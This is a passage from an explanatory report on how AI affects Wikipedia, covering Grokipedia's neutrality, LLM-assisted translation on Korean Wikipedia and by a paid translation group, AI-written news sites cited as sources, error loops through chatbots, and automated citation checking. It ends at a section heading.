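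Grokipedia is therefore better evidence of what happens when an LLM writes and nobody else can edit. Some parts of Wikipedia are close to this in practice, since an AI-written article on a minor company may pass one patroller and then go years without another careful reader. Most of the Grokipedia studies looked at famous topics, where Wikipedia's review is strongest, so the difference in neutrality between the two encyclopedias may be smaller on obscure topics.

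### Could AI correct human editors' bias?

Wikipedia's volunteers have their own biases, which some people hope AI could expose or correct. The four LLMs that rated politicians' biographies classified Wikipedia's versions as biased nearly 30% of the time. Vlahos and colleagues found that Wikipedia was slightly more favorable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration. They also cite earlier research that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia's articles to associate right-of-center figures with more negative sentiment. However, *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* warns that sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a neutral report of a death from hostile wording about a neutral subject.

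Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, thinks Grokipedia shows how AI can find missing context and add balance. He uses his own biography as an example. His Wikipedia article is about 700 words long and has no errors, but he complains that it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. His view is more credible because people rarely complain that an encyclopedia is too kind to them. But Grokipedia's article about him is 5,600 words long, and he found 32 errors in it. A second article confused him with another Bill Adair, who had a career in baseball.

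AI could also help by giving editors something to compare their work with. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. After Grokipedia launched, people edited biographies with a Grokipedia counterpart more than before, and the increase was larger where the two versions differed more. Perhaps editors saw the differences and improved the Wikipedia articles. But more editing doesn't necessarily make articles more neutral, since some of the newcomers may have come to fight over them.

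Using an LLM to judge neutrality is harder to defend. The four models in the politician study usually agreed on the direction of bias, but Claude rated only 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. An editor using Claude to look for biased biographies would flag almost six times as many as one using DeepSeek. Vlahos and colleagues did not check the ratings against human judgments. LLMs are also trained on Wikipedia, so they may have absorbed some of the biases they are meant to detect.

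What an LLM writes as neutral depends on the language of the prompt. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages. Each model wrote the case for a topic, the case against it and a neutral passage, and the study then located the neutral passage on a line between the two arguments. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the passage fell, and the choice of model for 12%. Two Wikipedia editions that used the same model to correct their articles could therefore end up with different versions of neutral, much as a translated article can import the judgments of the edition it came from.

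More modestly, editors could ask an LLM what an article leaves out, then look up the answers and decide how much space each deserves. This would probably improve Adair's biography, and the made-up details would never reach readers if the editors checked properly. None of these studies compared an LLM with experienced editors on how much space a view should get, which is the part of the neutrality policy editors would most need help with.

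## What happens when AI translates articles between language editions?

An LLM that translates a Wikipedia article doesn't have to choose the facts or find the references, because other volunteers have already written and sourced the original. That should make translation one of the safer uses of AI on Wikipedia. English Wikipedia's ban on LLM text exempts translation, provided the editor is proficient in both languages, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*.

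Results have varied a lot. On Korean Wikipedia, a few dozen mostly experienced volunteers used an LLM to add more than a quarter of the edition's new text in under ten months, faster than anyone could review it. On English Wikipedia, editors found that paid translators had published articles citing works unrelated to their subjects. The Greenlandic edition had so much machine-translated nonsense that its only active administrator spent his time deleting it.

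### Why smaller editions translate

Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as English Wikipedia but only 2.5% as many active editors, according to a Korean editor interviewed by Song and colleagues. The editor said Korean-language sources are relatively scarce, which leaves few ways to create articles other than translation.

Some smaller editions depend on translation even more. Zhu and Walker (2026), in *The AI Democratization Paradox*, found that translated articles made up 15 to 20% of the Lao, Punjabi and Hakka Chinese editions before 2019. They also checked how many of the most-viewed 5% of articles in each of the ten largest editions existed in the other nine. Most had only about 5 to 13% of the popular English articles, whereas English had over 60% of the popular Spanish and Portuguese ones.

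Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, counted 2.3 million research publications that other language editions of Wikipedia cite and the English edition does not. An editor who translates only from English will miss the material those publications were cited to support.

### What has to move besides the prose

Editors write Wikipedia articles in wikitext, a markup language that mixes prose with links, footnotes and templates. A template is a reusable block, such as the infobox of key facts at the top of a biography. A translated link has to point to the target edition's own article on that subject, if it has one. A copied infobox can break because the target edition's version may have a different name or expect different fields. Footnotes have to stay with the right claims even if the translation reorders the sentence. Korean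 editors told Song and colleagues that Google Translate and ordinary chatbots didn't handle all this reliably.

The Wikimedia Foundation's Content Translation tool, introduced in the mid-2010s, shows the source article beside a machine-translated draft and carries over formatting, links and citations. The editor corrects the draft and publishes it. Editors had created more than two million articles this way by late 2024.

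Zhu and Walker measured what happened when the Foundation added Google Translate to the tool in January 2019. Of the 132 editions they studied, Google supported 78 from the start and another 12 by August 2020, which left 42 for comparison. In the last six months of 2020, editions with Google Translate each produced about 119 more translated articles a month than they otherwise would have, a 139% increase on the average of 85.4 before the change.

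Quality didn't appear to fall. Wikipedians deleted a smaller share of translated articles after the change, and an automated score for structure rose slightly. Neither is a good measure of accuracy. The score rises with features such as references and sections, so a fluent mistranslation that kept its footnotes would score well. Deletion depends on somebody reading the article and objecting, so an edition with five active editors might delete very little, whatever the quality. The quality comparison also only covered articles before and after the change, without the control group that makes the 139% figure convincing.

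The largest editions gained three to four times as many articles as mid-sized ones and over ten times as many as the smallest. Zhu and Walker attribute the gap to the other resources an edition needs, especially enough editors to correct the drafts. The share of translations made from English also rose from 68% to 81%.

### How Korean Wikipedia got its own tool

Korean editors were not very happy with Content Translation. It handled templates that differ between editions poorly, and its Korean was so poor that one editor preferred to translate from scratch. In late 2024, people on the edition's main discussion page started suggesting AI editing bots, and Wikimedia Korea, the local association of Wikipedia supporters, pointed them to its funding program. A longtime contributor then built WikiVault with the association's money and feedback.

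Before the LLM translates an article, WikiVault tidies the English wikitext and looks up the Korean counterparts of links and templates. Afterwards, it cleans up the result and repairs structural problems. It also keeps the prose in the plain, non-honorific register that Korean Wikipedia uses. The developer chose to leave some broken templates visible because an important missing template may be worth creating. WikiVault can also draft an article from a Google search, but that feature accounted for around 1% of its use.

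WikiVault's creators released it in spring 2025 without a community debate, which Korean Wikipedia didn't require for a tool of this kind. One interviewed editor had watched other editions argue about AI at length and expected an "exhausting and unproductive" discussion if nobody could try the tool first. The creators could take the tool down if the response was bad.

This is much looser than the approval process for bots on English Wikipedia, but WikiVault had some safeguards. Editors had to switch it on in their preferences, a step meant to stop people from creating many articles that others would have to clean up. A notice reminded users that they had to review the translation. Every WikiVault edit also carries a tag, which Wikimedia Korea requested.

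### What 55 editors did with it

Song and colleagues interviewed ten WikiVault users and analyzed Korean Wikipedia's edit logs from July 2024 to 23 February 2026. Only 55 people had used the tool in articles. They made 0.63% of the edits after its launch, but created 7,607 articles (11.1% of all new ones), an average of 138 each, and supplied 27.0% of the added text. Nearly 80% of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it.

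The 27% figure is a share of bytes, which include footnotes and template code as well as prose. A translated article keeps all its references (one interviewee mentioned around 120 in an English article on a musical), so the share of new sentences that readers see may be lower.

To see what happened to the articles afterwards, Song and colleagues matched them with similar ones that nobody had edited with WikiVault. They matched 1,767 existing articles on age, length, topic and popularity, then compared how both groups changed from the week before the WikiVault edit. New articles have no earlier history, so the researchers matched 4,360 of them with articles from the same week and broad subject area that also had an English counterpart.

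| Compared with matched articles | Existing articles edited with WikiVault | New articles created with WikiVault |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.6 times as long after four weeks | 1.65 times as long after 12 weeks |
| Chance of losing some content | 5.4 percentage points higher in the next week | 13.6 points higher in the week of creation, 2.0 in the next |
| Chance of a non-bot edit | 8.2 points higher in the next week | 1.9 points lower in the next week |
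| Page views | About twice as many after four weeks | 30% more in the next week, about half as many after 12 weeks |

The 13.6-point difference may have causes other than bad translation. The measure counts any removal of content, whether the author was tidying a draft or someone else was deleting a mistake. One interviewee usually published WikiVault's output at once and planned to review it later, which would produce removals soon after creation. Longer articles also have more content to remove. The new articles were not matched by author, so some of the difference may come from the habits of the people who chose to use WikiVault.

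New WikiVault articles started out 68% longer than their partners and were still 65% longer after 12 weeks, so most of the text stayed. Other people don't seem to have edited them much more than they edited ordinary new articles. Any mistakes left in a translation after its first week probably remained.

The interviews suggest that reviewers couldn't keep up. Korean Wikipedia already had a category for unreviewed translations, and one editor said 3,366 were waiting there. Volunteers set up a separate category for WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through it, but the backlog persisted. One WikiVault supporter feared that someone would propose banning AI altogether, and suggested a limit instead. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit per user on 23 February 2026. The study's data end on the same day, so they can't show whether the limit helped.

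### Are the Korean translations accurate?

Song and colleagues did not compare a sample of translations with the English originals or check whether the cited sources supported the text, and they acknowledge that their quantitative analyses don't directly assess the effects on knowledge. They interviewed only people who used WikiVault. One of the paper's authors is a member of Wikimedia Korea, which funded it.

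Users described reviewing the translations with very different levels of care. One compared the English article with both WikiVault's version and Google Translate's before revising anything. Another found WikiVault's Korean hard to tell from their own and saw no need for extensive review. Sources were even harder to check because some required library access and were often difficult to get in Korea, and the second editor said, "Ultimately, you have to trust it."

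That trust is only partly justified. In the test by Walden and colleagues, about 27% of cited claims in English Wikipedia biographies lacked support in their sources. If the articles that Korean editors chose were similar, even a flawless translation of one with 20 cited claims would carry over about five unsupported claims already in the English article. A long translated article with dozens of references may still be better sourced than the short Korean article it replaces, or better than having no article at all.

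### Whose judgments come with the text?

A Korean administrator gave Song and colleagues an example of how an accurate translation can break the neutrality policy of another language edition. English Wikipedia may call an athlete "one of the world's best" if a good source does, but in this administrator's view, Korean Wikipedia's reading of the policy rules out such praise even with a source. Someone who checked only the translation and the footnote would approve the sentence.

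Translations also import the source article's choices about what to include. One interviewee called the English article on Malaysia well written but thought it could differ from how Malaysians see their country and from what Korean readers need to know. Another often added background that English editors had assumed their readers knew. Names can carry a point of view too. The English edition spelled some Central Asian names in a way derived from Russian, and the administrator had to change them to Uzbek or other local forms.

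All this could happen when people translated by hand, but a translator working line by line has more chances to notice it. The administrator reported that, since WikiVault arrived, they had seen more editors treat English Wikipedia's infoboxes and style as correct. This is one person's impression, and the study didn't compare the content of articles to test it.

WikiVault also made only some kinds of work easier. An editor who translates from Japanese still did much of the translation line by line. The same editor used the drafting feature for an article on gochujang-jjigae, a Korean stew, and got a usable outline, but had to start the research again because the sources were blogs and columns that Wikipedia wouldn't accept. So the tool helped most with subjects that English Wikipedia already covered, and least with Korean ones.

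Korean editors said they worried about becoming "a mirror of English Wikipedia" and organized an event to write about local subjects. One editor traveled to the towns of Gongju and Buyeo to photograph them and collect material. Another noticed that articles increasingly needed something unique to Korean Wikipedia to earn the edition's top quality rating. The amount of text added to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable after WikiVault's launch, so the imports don't seem to have displaced local writing. But WikiVault had only 55 users, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if most editors adopted it.

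### The Open Knowledge Association

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, has had problems on English Wikipedia. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that about 80 translators published 10,000 articles in three years, roughly half of them on the Spanish and Portuguese editions.

404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes errors that editors found in translated articles. A draft on the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but Lebleu, the co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, looked up the page and found that it didn't mention them. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs whose sources were unrelated to the text. Other translations had swapped sources, added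 sentences with no source, or broken formatting. Editors also complained that many of the translators had poor English and didn't read through their work.

Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list to avoid cherry-picking bad ones. That makes the errors harder to dismiss as rare, but a few articles are not enough to estimate how often they occur.

OKA's translators used general-purpose chatbots. They were instructed in a public spreadsheet to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and adopt suggestions that made it more readable without changing the meaning. An earlier version of the spreadsheet recommended Grok. This copyediting happens after the translation is finished, so it adds another point at which a model can alter a claim.

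Zimmermann replied that OKA requires human review and that senior editors check samples. He thinks the main danger is that translators act as editors by filling gaps or adding material. In the most serious case, a translator added content that wasn't in the original and cited an unrelated page for it. Under the levels of assistance described earlier, that work had changed from translation to drafting, so it no longer had the protection of starting from a sourced article.

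He also reported on OKA's late-2025 evaluation of 119 AI-assisted translations in ten language pairs. Translators had changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. About three-quarters of their corrections fixed problems that the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5 and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

These figures come from comparing the AI drafts with what the translators published, so they count only the problems that translators caught. The La Bourdonnaye citation is the kind of error they can miss. Zimmermann also says that editors had flagged "well under 1%" of the 10,000 articles, but some of the unflagged articles may never have been checked. He argues that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or suspensions. His argument would be more persuasive if somebody had checked a random sample of the articles.

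Pay and speed are also in dispute. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas, but an OKA job listing offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. The articles in OKA's own evaluation took about nine hours each (1,068 hours for 119 articles). At that pace, a translator working 40 hours a week would finish between four and five. A translator who finished 20 would have two hours for each, which might be enough for short articles but not for checking the sources of long ones.

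English Wikipedia's editors decided to set a rule for OKA's translators rather than ban the organization. A translator who receives four correctly applied warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete the translator's work without proving each article faulty, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. Zimmermann accepted the rule but would have preferred one that applied to everybody.

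OKA also tightened its instructions. Translators must now personally check that a sentence's inline sources support it before translating it. OKA is also testing a second LLM that highlights possible discrepancies between the translation and the original, and is considering peer review before publication. The sourcing rule is the more important change, because a comparison with the original would catch an added paragraph but not a bad citation that was already there. If translators follow the rule, their articles could be better sourced than the originals, though also shorter and considerably slower to produce.

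### When hardly anyone can read the result

English Wikipedia had people who could look up a French book and object, but many small editions lack editors who can do this kind of checking. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers in four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also examined the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages.

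About 60,000 people in Greenland speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia in two decades. People who didn't know the language had written nearly all of it. Most articles were very short or unintelligible, and machine translation often produced nonsense that a reader abroad might have mistaken for real Greenlandic. The one active administrator, Kenneth Wehr, had studied the language and kept deleting such text. Better software might have produced fewer bad sentences, but the edition would still have had almost nobody who could check them. In 2025, the committee responsible for Wikimedia's language editions concluded that the project should close and that anything worth keeping should move to a site for trial editions.

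Human editing doesn't always improve a machine translation. *Evaluating Native-Speaker Preferences on Machine Translation and Post-Edits for Five African Languages* (El Oirghi, Gwadabe and Carpuat, 2026) used passages from the Content Translation tool, which keeps both the machine's draft and the editor's version. Three native speakers of each language compared the two without knowing which was which. They preferred the raw machine translation 86% of the time in Zulu and 62% in Igbo. They mostly preferred it in Swahili too, although they often disagreed with each other. In the other two languages they mostly preferred the edited version, choosing the machine translation 27% of the time in Yoruba and barely 4% in Hausa.

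The judges chose mainly on fluency, but they also noted that editors had omitted information or added some that wasn't in the English original. Some of those changes may have been deliberate, for instance to suit local readers. The test also excluded passages that editors had rewritten heavily and those where the machine's draft scored badly, which are the cases where a human editor is likely to help most. The results therefore don't show that Zulu Wikipedia should publish raw output. The gap between Zulu and Hausa does suggest that human review can differ greatly between two editions using the same tool.

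An outside institution can also provide reviewers for a small edition. The National Library of Wales' *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* describes a government-funded project to create 1,000 Welsh biographies of people in film, television and music. The biographies' infoboxes come directly from Wikidata, the central database, which already holds much of the information in Welsh, so that part needs no translation. The library keeps people responsible for all the content. No institution did anything comparable for Greenlandic Wikipedia.

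### Review capacity, language skill and traceable edits

The evidence doesn't show whether WikiVault's translations are more accurate than OKA's. Lebleu checked the sources behind some of OKA's translations, but nobody has published a similar check of WikiVault's Korean articles, which might contain just as many misplaced citations.

There are still reasons to expect fewer errors from WikiVault users. Most were veterans who knew their edition's rules and had a reputation in its community. OKA says its editors are usually new and have no experience of Wikipedia. They could learn, and some presumably became very good, but they were learning on live articles, with chatbot text fluent enough to hide what they had missed.

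A reviewer of a translated article has to understand the original to notice a changed meaning, write the target language well enough to fix awkward sentences, and read the cited sources, which may be in a third language. Few volunteers can do all of that for any given article, even in large editions. English Wikipedia's rule on OKA applies only there, so the Spanish and Portuguese articles by OKA's translators depend on whatever checking those editions do.

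In both cases, people could trace the translations, which helped them scrutinize the work. OKA's translators declare on their user pages that they are paid, and they kept a public list of articles, so critics knew which ones to check. WikiVault's tag is more precise because it marks individual edits, so Korean editors could count the unreviewed articles and use those numbers when debating a limit. A researcher could also use the tag to draw a random sample of the 7,607 new articles and have bilingual readers check them against the English text and its sources.

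## How do errors pass between Wikipedia, AI-written websites and chatbots?

An AI-generated error can enter a Wikipedia article even if nobody edits the article with AI. A volunteer may read an AI-written web page, reword a false claim from it and cite the page. An AI detector can't catch this because a person wrote the text in the article. Checking the citation doesn't reveal the error either, because the page does contain the claim. In November 2026, a count of references to French-language websites of this kind came to more than 30,000. There is much less evidence on how often such errors pass through chatbots and back into Wikipedia.

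### When the source does contain the claim

A patroller could expose most of the bad citations in Wiki Education's audit by reading the sources. But if an AI-written source contains the same error as the article, reading it makes the claim look more reliable. Suppose a bridge opened in 1926, but a site says 1962 and a Wikipedia article cites it for that date. An editor or a program that compared the article with the site would find that the dates match.

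Wikipedia's verifiability policy also requires the source to be reliable, which this one isn't. But an editor may not recognize that, because the operators of these sites copy the look and vocabulary of the press.

Citing only well-known outlets keeps some of these errors out of Wikipedia, but not all. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that American libraries received a wave of requests for nonexistent books in May 2025. Some readers had found the titles in AI-generated reading lists published by reputable newspapers, including the *Chicago Sun-Times*. A Wikipedia editor could have cited one of those lists in good faith.

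AI-written research papers are even harder to reject, because Wikipedia's editors generally rank peer-reviewed work among the best sources. We can't tell from retractions how many such papers there are. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but El Louadi notes that the usual list of reasons for retraction did not yet include fraudulent use of AI.

### The French count of November 2026

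The French technology news outlet Next keeps a list of French-language news sites that its journalists have judged to be AI-generated. The list grew from 1,000 sites in January 2025 to nearly 20,000 in November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), a joint statement by Next and Wikimédia France. Some of that growth probably comes from more thorough searching, since users of Next's browser extension have sent in more than 5,000 reports.

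Wikipedia articles cite 2,187 AI-written news sites in more than 30,000 references and footnotes, or about 14 per site, according to *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), the French research bulletin LaLIST's summary of an article by Next. If all these references are in the French edition, which has more than 2.5 million articles, they appear in at most about 1.2% of its articles.

Editors can come across AI-generated news sites without looking for them, because Google Discover and Microsoft's MSN recommend them to readers. GESTE, Médiamétrie and Next's *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) measured the audience of 232 sites that either service had recommended, and found that nearly 40% of French people visited them. GESTE represents online publishers, who compete with such sites for readers, but Médiamétrie, an audience-measurement company, did the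 measuring.

Two of these sites may not be independent sources either. Next (2025) traced 251 widely recommended sites to 85 publishers. An editor who looks for a second source to confirm a claim could easily find another site from the same publisher.

Some of the 30,000 references may support true claims, because an AI-written page can be right, especially if it paraphrases a real newspaper story. Next's December 2025 list also covered sites that were AI-generated "wholly or partly", so some references may lead to pages that people wrote. Nobody has published a check of how many of the cited claims are false.

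The list seems accurate. In 2025, Next gave Wikipedia's editors a first batch of just over 800 cited sites, and Truong reports that they found no false positives when they checked it. If they checked all 800, a method that wrongly listed about 0.3% of sites would still have had about a 9% chance of producing no false positives in that batch. At that rate, only about 60 of 20,000 sites would be wrongly listed. A bigger concern is that Next may have examined the later sites less carefully than the first ones.

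Volunteers are cleaning up references to 31 of the sites in December 2026, one for each day of the month. Next and Wikimédia France also want to stop editors from adding new references, which Truong says happens daily. At 31 sites a month, volunteers would need almost six years to get through all 2,187, though they can start with the most heavily cited.

Editors also have to decide what to do about each reference. Deleting only the footnote leaves the claim in place without a source. Finding a better source, or establishing that there isn't one, takes longer. At an optimistic five minutes per reference, 30,000 references would take 2,500 hours. Meanwhile, anyone who translates an affected article can copy the footnote into another language edition, where editors may not know the French site.

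### The older loop through the press

Errors passed between Wikipedia and the press long before chatbots were involved. Someone adds a false claim to Wikipedia without a source, and a journalist repeats it without mentioning Wikipedia. An editor looking for a source then finds the journalist's article and cites it. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

In 2007, an editor wrote in Wikipedia's article on rabbits that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of them a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010, then returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit. By then authors were using it in books, so the claim had arguably become true.

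These errors can be hard to remove even when editors know about them. In 2009, somebody wrote on Wikipedia that the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, was released in 1991, and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the year was 1989. But Wikipedia normally treats the BBC as a reliable secondary source, so the wrong year stayed until 2019, when an American television station covered the mistake and gave editors a source to cite.

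The problem can occur without Wikipedia. El Louadi also describes an 1887 Czech paper whose title began "O úplavici" ("About dysentery"). A German journal left out the author's name, indexers mistook the title for a person, and researchers cited a "Dr. O. Uplavici" for about 50 years.

Wikipedia keeps dated versions of its articles, so readers can check whether a claim appeared there before the cited source was published. If it did, the source may have copied it from Wikipedia. This check is less useful when the source is an AI-written site that gives a false date or no date, or that copied the claim through a chatbot.

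### How a chatbot can shorten the loop

An edit to Wikipedia can reach a chatbot in two ways. Developers may include the edited text in the data they use to train their next model, which takes months. Or the chatbot may search the web when somebody asks a question and read the current version of the article.

The second way works for recent facts. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o-mini multiple-choice questions about news from 2024, after its training data ended. It answered 67% correctly from memory, and 83% when a program first fetched three relevant passages from a collection of news articles. The same process would fetch a false sentence just as readily, which allows a faster version of the old loop:

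1. Somebody adds a false claim to a Wikipedia article.
2. Before anyone reverts it, a chatbot reads the article and repeats the claim in an answer.
3. The operator of a website publishes the answer as a news story, perhaps automatically.
4. An editor looking for a source finds the story and cites it. The claim now passes a check against its source.
5. The next chatbot that searches finds both the article and the story, which look like two sources that agree.

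A journalist who repeated an error from Wikipedia had to read the article and write the story, and might have phoned someone to check. On an automated site, nobody does this. Once the site has copied the error, reverting it on Wikipedia doesn't correct the copy, so an editor can later add the claim back and cite the site as its source.

How often journalists and automated sites copy from Wikipedia matters because most errors on its busy pages don't last long. Suppose journalists copy from an article about once a month, at random times. An error that stays up for a day has about a 3% chance of being there when one of them does. If automated sites copy from the article once a day on average, the chance is 63%. These rates are invented, but they show how editors might revert an error quickly enough to keep it out of newspapers but not out of chatbots.

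It is unclear how quickly chatbots pick up Wikipedia edits. El Louadi repeats an estimate that a newly approved article appears in Google's results after about 15 minutes. New articles normally have to be reviewed by a patroller before they can appear there, but edits to existing articles usually don't. Sage Ross of Wiki Education has said that chatbots pick up new edits quickly, but gave no figures. Each step in the list is plausible, but there doesn't seem to be a published case that follows one false claim through all five.

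The speed matters less on obscure topics, because errors already had plenty of time to spread. Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal deity, stayed on Wikipedia for nine years.

### Measuring AI's influence from changes in wording

Huang and colleagues also tried to measure how much LLMs have already changed Wikipedia's text. Their 2026 study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* combines observations of real articles with simulations. The often-quoted figure of about 1% comes from the observations.

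The researchers took snapshots of English articles in eight subject categories, such as biology and sports, on 1 January of each year from 2018 to 2025. Each category had 31,000 to 55,000 articles. To learn which words an LLM uses unusually often, they had GPT-4o-mini revise text from the January 2022 versions of Featured Articles, Wikipedia's highest-rated articles, and compared each word's frequency before and after the revision.

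For a single word, the estimate is

LLM influence = (frequency now − frequency in 2018–2020) ÷ change expected if GPT-4o-mini had revised everything

Suppose a word used to appear 1,000 times per million words, and GPT-4o-mini's revisions make it 50% more common. If the model had revised all of Wikipedia, the word would appear 1,500 times. If it now appears 1,005 times, it has made 5 of the expected 500 extra appearances, so the estimate is 1%. Huang and colleagues combined many words with a least-squares fit, which gives more weight to words with larger expected changes:

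LLM influence = Σ (actual change × expected change) ÷ Σ (expected change)²

Language also changes for other reasons. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same calculation for 2018 to 2022, fitted a straight line to the results, extended it to 2025, and subtracted it from the estimates for 2023 to 2025. They tried 800 settings for choosing the words and kept the 18 that gave the most regular trends before ChatGPT. After the subtraction, the estimated influence of language models was about 1% in certain categories, and slightly more in some.

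That means the wording has shifted about as much as it would if GPT-4o-mini had revised 1% of the text. It doesn't mean that an LLM wrote 1% of the articles. Unlike the detector-based estimates, this estimate covers old text as well as new.

The estimate is fragile because it extends a line from five yearly points by another three years, which could introduce an error much larger than the 1% effect. One of the word sets has 115 words, including "however" and "significant" but also "killed", "victory" and "players", which can become more common because articles cover more wars or more football. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that different words give different estimates. The latest snapshot is almost two years old.

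Other features of the real articles mostly changed in the way LLM revision would change them. For example, sentences grew longer and auxiliary verbs became slightly less common, but the passive voice didn't follow the pattern. The rise in sentence length covers 2020 to 2025, so it may have started before ChatGPT existed.

### Simulated damage to translation tests

Developers often test translation programs on sentences from Wikipedia. In Flores, one such benchmark, each English sentence comes with reference translations in many languages, and a program scores well if its output resembles the reference. Huang and colleagues replaced the references in 11 languages with translations by GPT-4o-mini, then retested three older translation programs.

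With GPT-4o-mini's reference translations, scores usually went up and the ranking of models could change. In French, Facebook's model had scored 87.0 against 88.4 for a rival from Helsinki, but with the new references it scored 96.8 against 89.4. Facebook's model presumably writes French more like GPT-4o-mini does, which doesn't mean it translates better. The paper gives two conflicting pairs of German scores for a third model, so the direction of the changes is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

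This simulation assumed complete replacement, whereas the observed influence on Wikipedia was about 1%. It also changed only the translations of Wikipedia's English sentences. AI text on Wikipedia would therefore cause this problem mainly if somebody built a new benchmark from LLM-translated articles, such as those on Korean Wikipedia.

### Simulated damage to question answering

The other simulation is closer to what a chatbot does when it searches. Huang and colleagues used articles from Wikinews, the Wikimedia Foundation's news site, rather than Wikipedia. They had LLMs write more than 1,800 multiple-choice questions about the original articles, then had LLMs revise the articles. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each answered the questions using either the three passages most similar to the question or the whole article.

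The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions it wrote itself, averaged over news from 2020 to 2024 and weighted by the number of questions. It got 75% right without any text to consult.

| Text the model could consult | Three passages | Whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 84.5% | 93.2% |

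Revision by GPT-4o-mini did almost no harm here, while Gemini 1.5 Flash evidently dropped details needed to answer the questions. Gemini 3, a much newer model, dropped fewer. On the 2024 news alone, GPT-4o-mini's revisions lowered accuracy with three passages in five of the six combinations of question writer and answering model, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points, or between 4 and 10 of the 240 questions that each question writer produced for that year.

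One of the failures shows how copyediting can cause an error without adding a false statement. The original article said that the International Space Station released a pallet of old batteries on 11 March 2021. The revised version said only "March 2021", so checking it against the source would not have revealed a mistake. When asked for the exact date, the answering model chose 8 March.

Huang and colleagues asked the model only to revise the news, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when a volunteer reviews the result or asks the model to keep every date. If an AI-written site rewords a Wikipedia article and a chatbot then rewords the site, each round may lose more information, but the experiment tested only one round.

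### Do models get worse by training on AI text?

Some researchers fear a slower loop, in which models degrade because they learn from the output of earlier models. Wikipedia could be part of this loop because developers train models on it; it was one of the five datasets used to train GPT-3. Huang and colleagues warn of "harmful feedback loops" in a single sentence, citing a 2023 paper by Shumailov and colleagues. Huang's team didn't observe or simulate the effect on Wikipedia, and didn't train a language model in their experiments.

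In the extreme case where each AI model is trained only on text written by the previous one, more and more rare facts would disappear over many generations, while common ones survived. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new texts at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a second model trained only on those texts can't learn it.

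That example assumes the developers train only on the new texts. If they keep the original texts too, the fact is still there to learn, though it makes up a smaller share of the training data. Wikipedia's dated page histories make this fairly easy, because a developer can download articles as they stood before ChatGPT. But for more recent events and newly covered topics, a developer has to rely on newer text and the sources it cites, some of which an LLM may have written.

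## Can AI improve Wikipedia by checking it?

An LLM that reviews an article is less risky than one that writes it, because nothing in the article changes until a person agrees with the criticism. Such programs have found real mistakes, even in Wikipedia's highest-rated articles. But on ordinary articles, most of their warnings about citations are probably wrong, and they can't evaluate almost half of newly added citations. Whether they help depends on how much checking people did before and whether they keep doing it.

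### How a citation checker works

A citation checker compares a claim in an article with the source cited for it. The first three steps below follow Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a ticket in which Foundation staff and volunteers discuss running such checks on Wikipedia. Some tools add the last two steps.

1. Isolate the claim. The program may take the whole sentence, take everything since the previous footnote, or have a language model pick out the relevant words.
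2. Fetch the source. The program follows the link, downloads the page and strips out menus and legal notices.
3. Test for support. A model compares the claim with the text and decides whether the source supports it fully, partly or not at all.
4. Rank the doubtful cases, so that people can start with the worst.
5. Propose a better source from the web.

A person then decides what to do, as with the scores from ORES.

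Isolating the claim to check is hard because one sentence can contain several. One sentence in the Foundation's sample said that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The staff member who collected the sample counted four separate claims in it, including that A&M is a major label. The first 50 sentences he examined averaged 4.5 claims each. If a source confirmed the deal and its date but didn't call A&M a major label, many editors would accept it, but a strict program would report a problem.

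Fetching the source fails more often. The sample came from 300 edits to English Wikipedia in December 2025, which yielded 251 claims with a usable link. The program retrieved a page for 192 of them, but some of those pages were paywalls or had text it couldn't extract. Other citations were to books and had no link. The staff member estimated that a checker couldn't give a verdict on almost half of new citations, and he expected that share to rise as more websites block automated visitors.

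### SIDE, a checker from before ChatGPT

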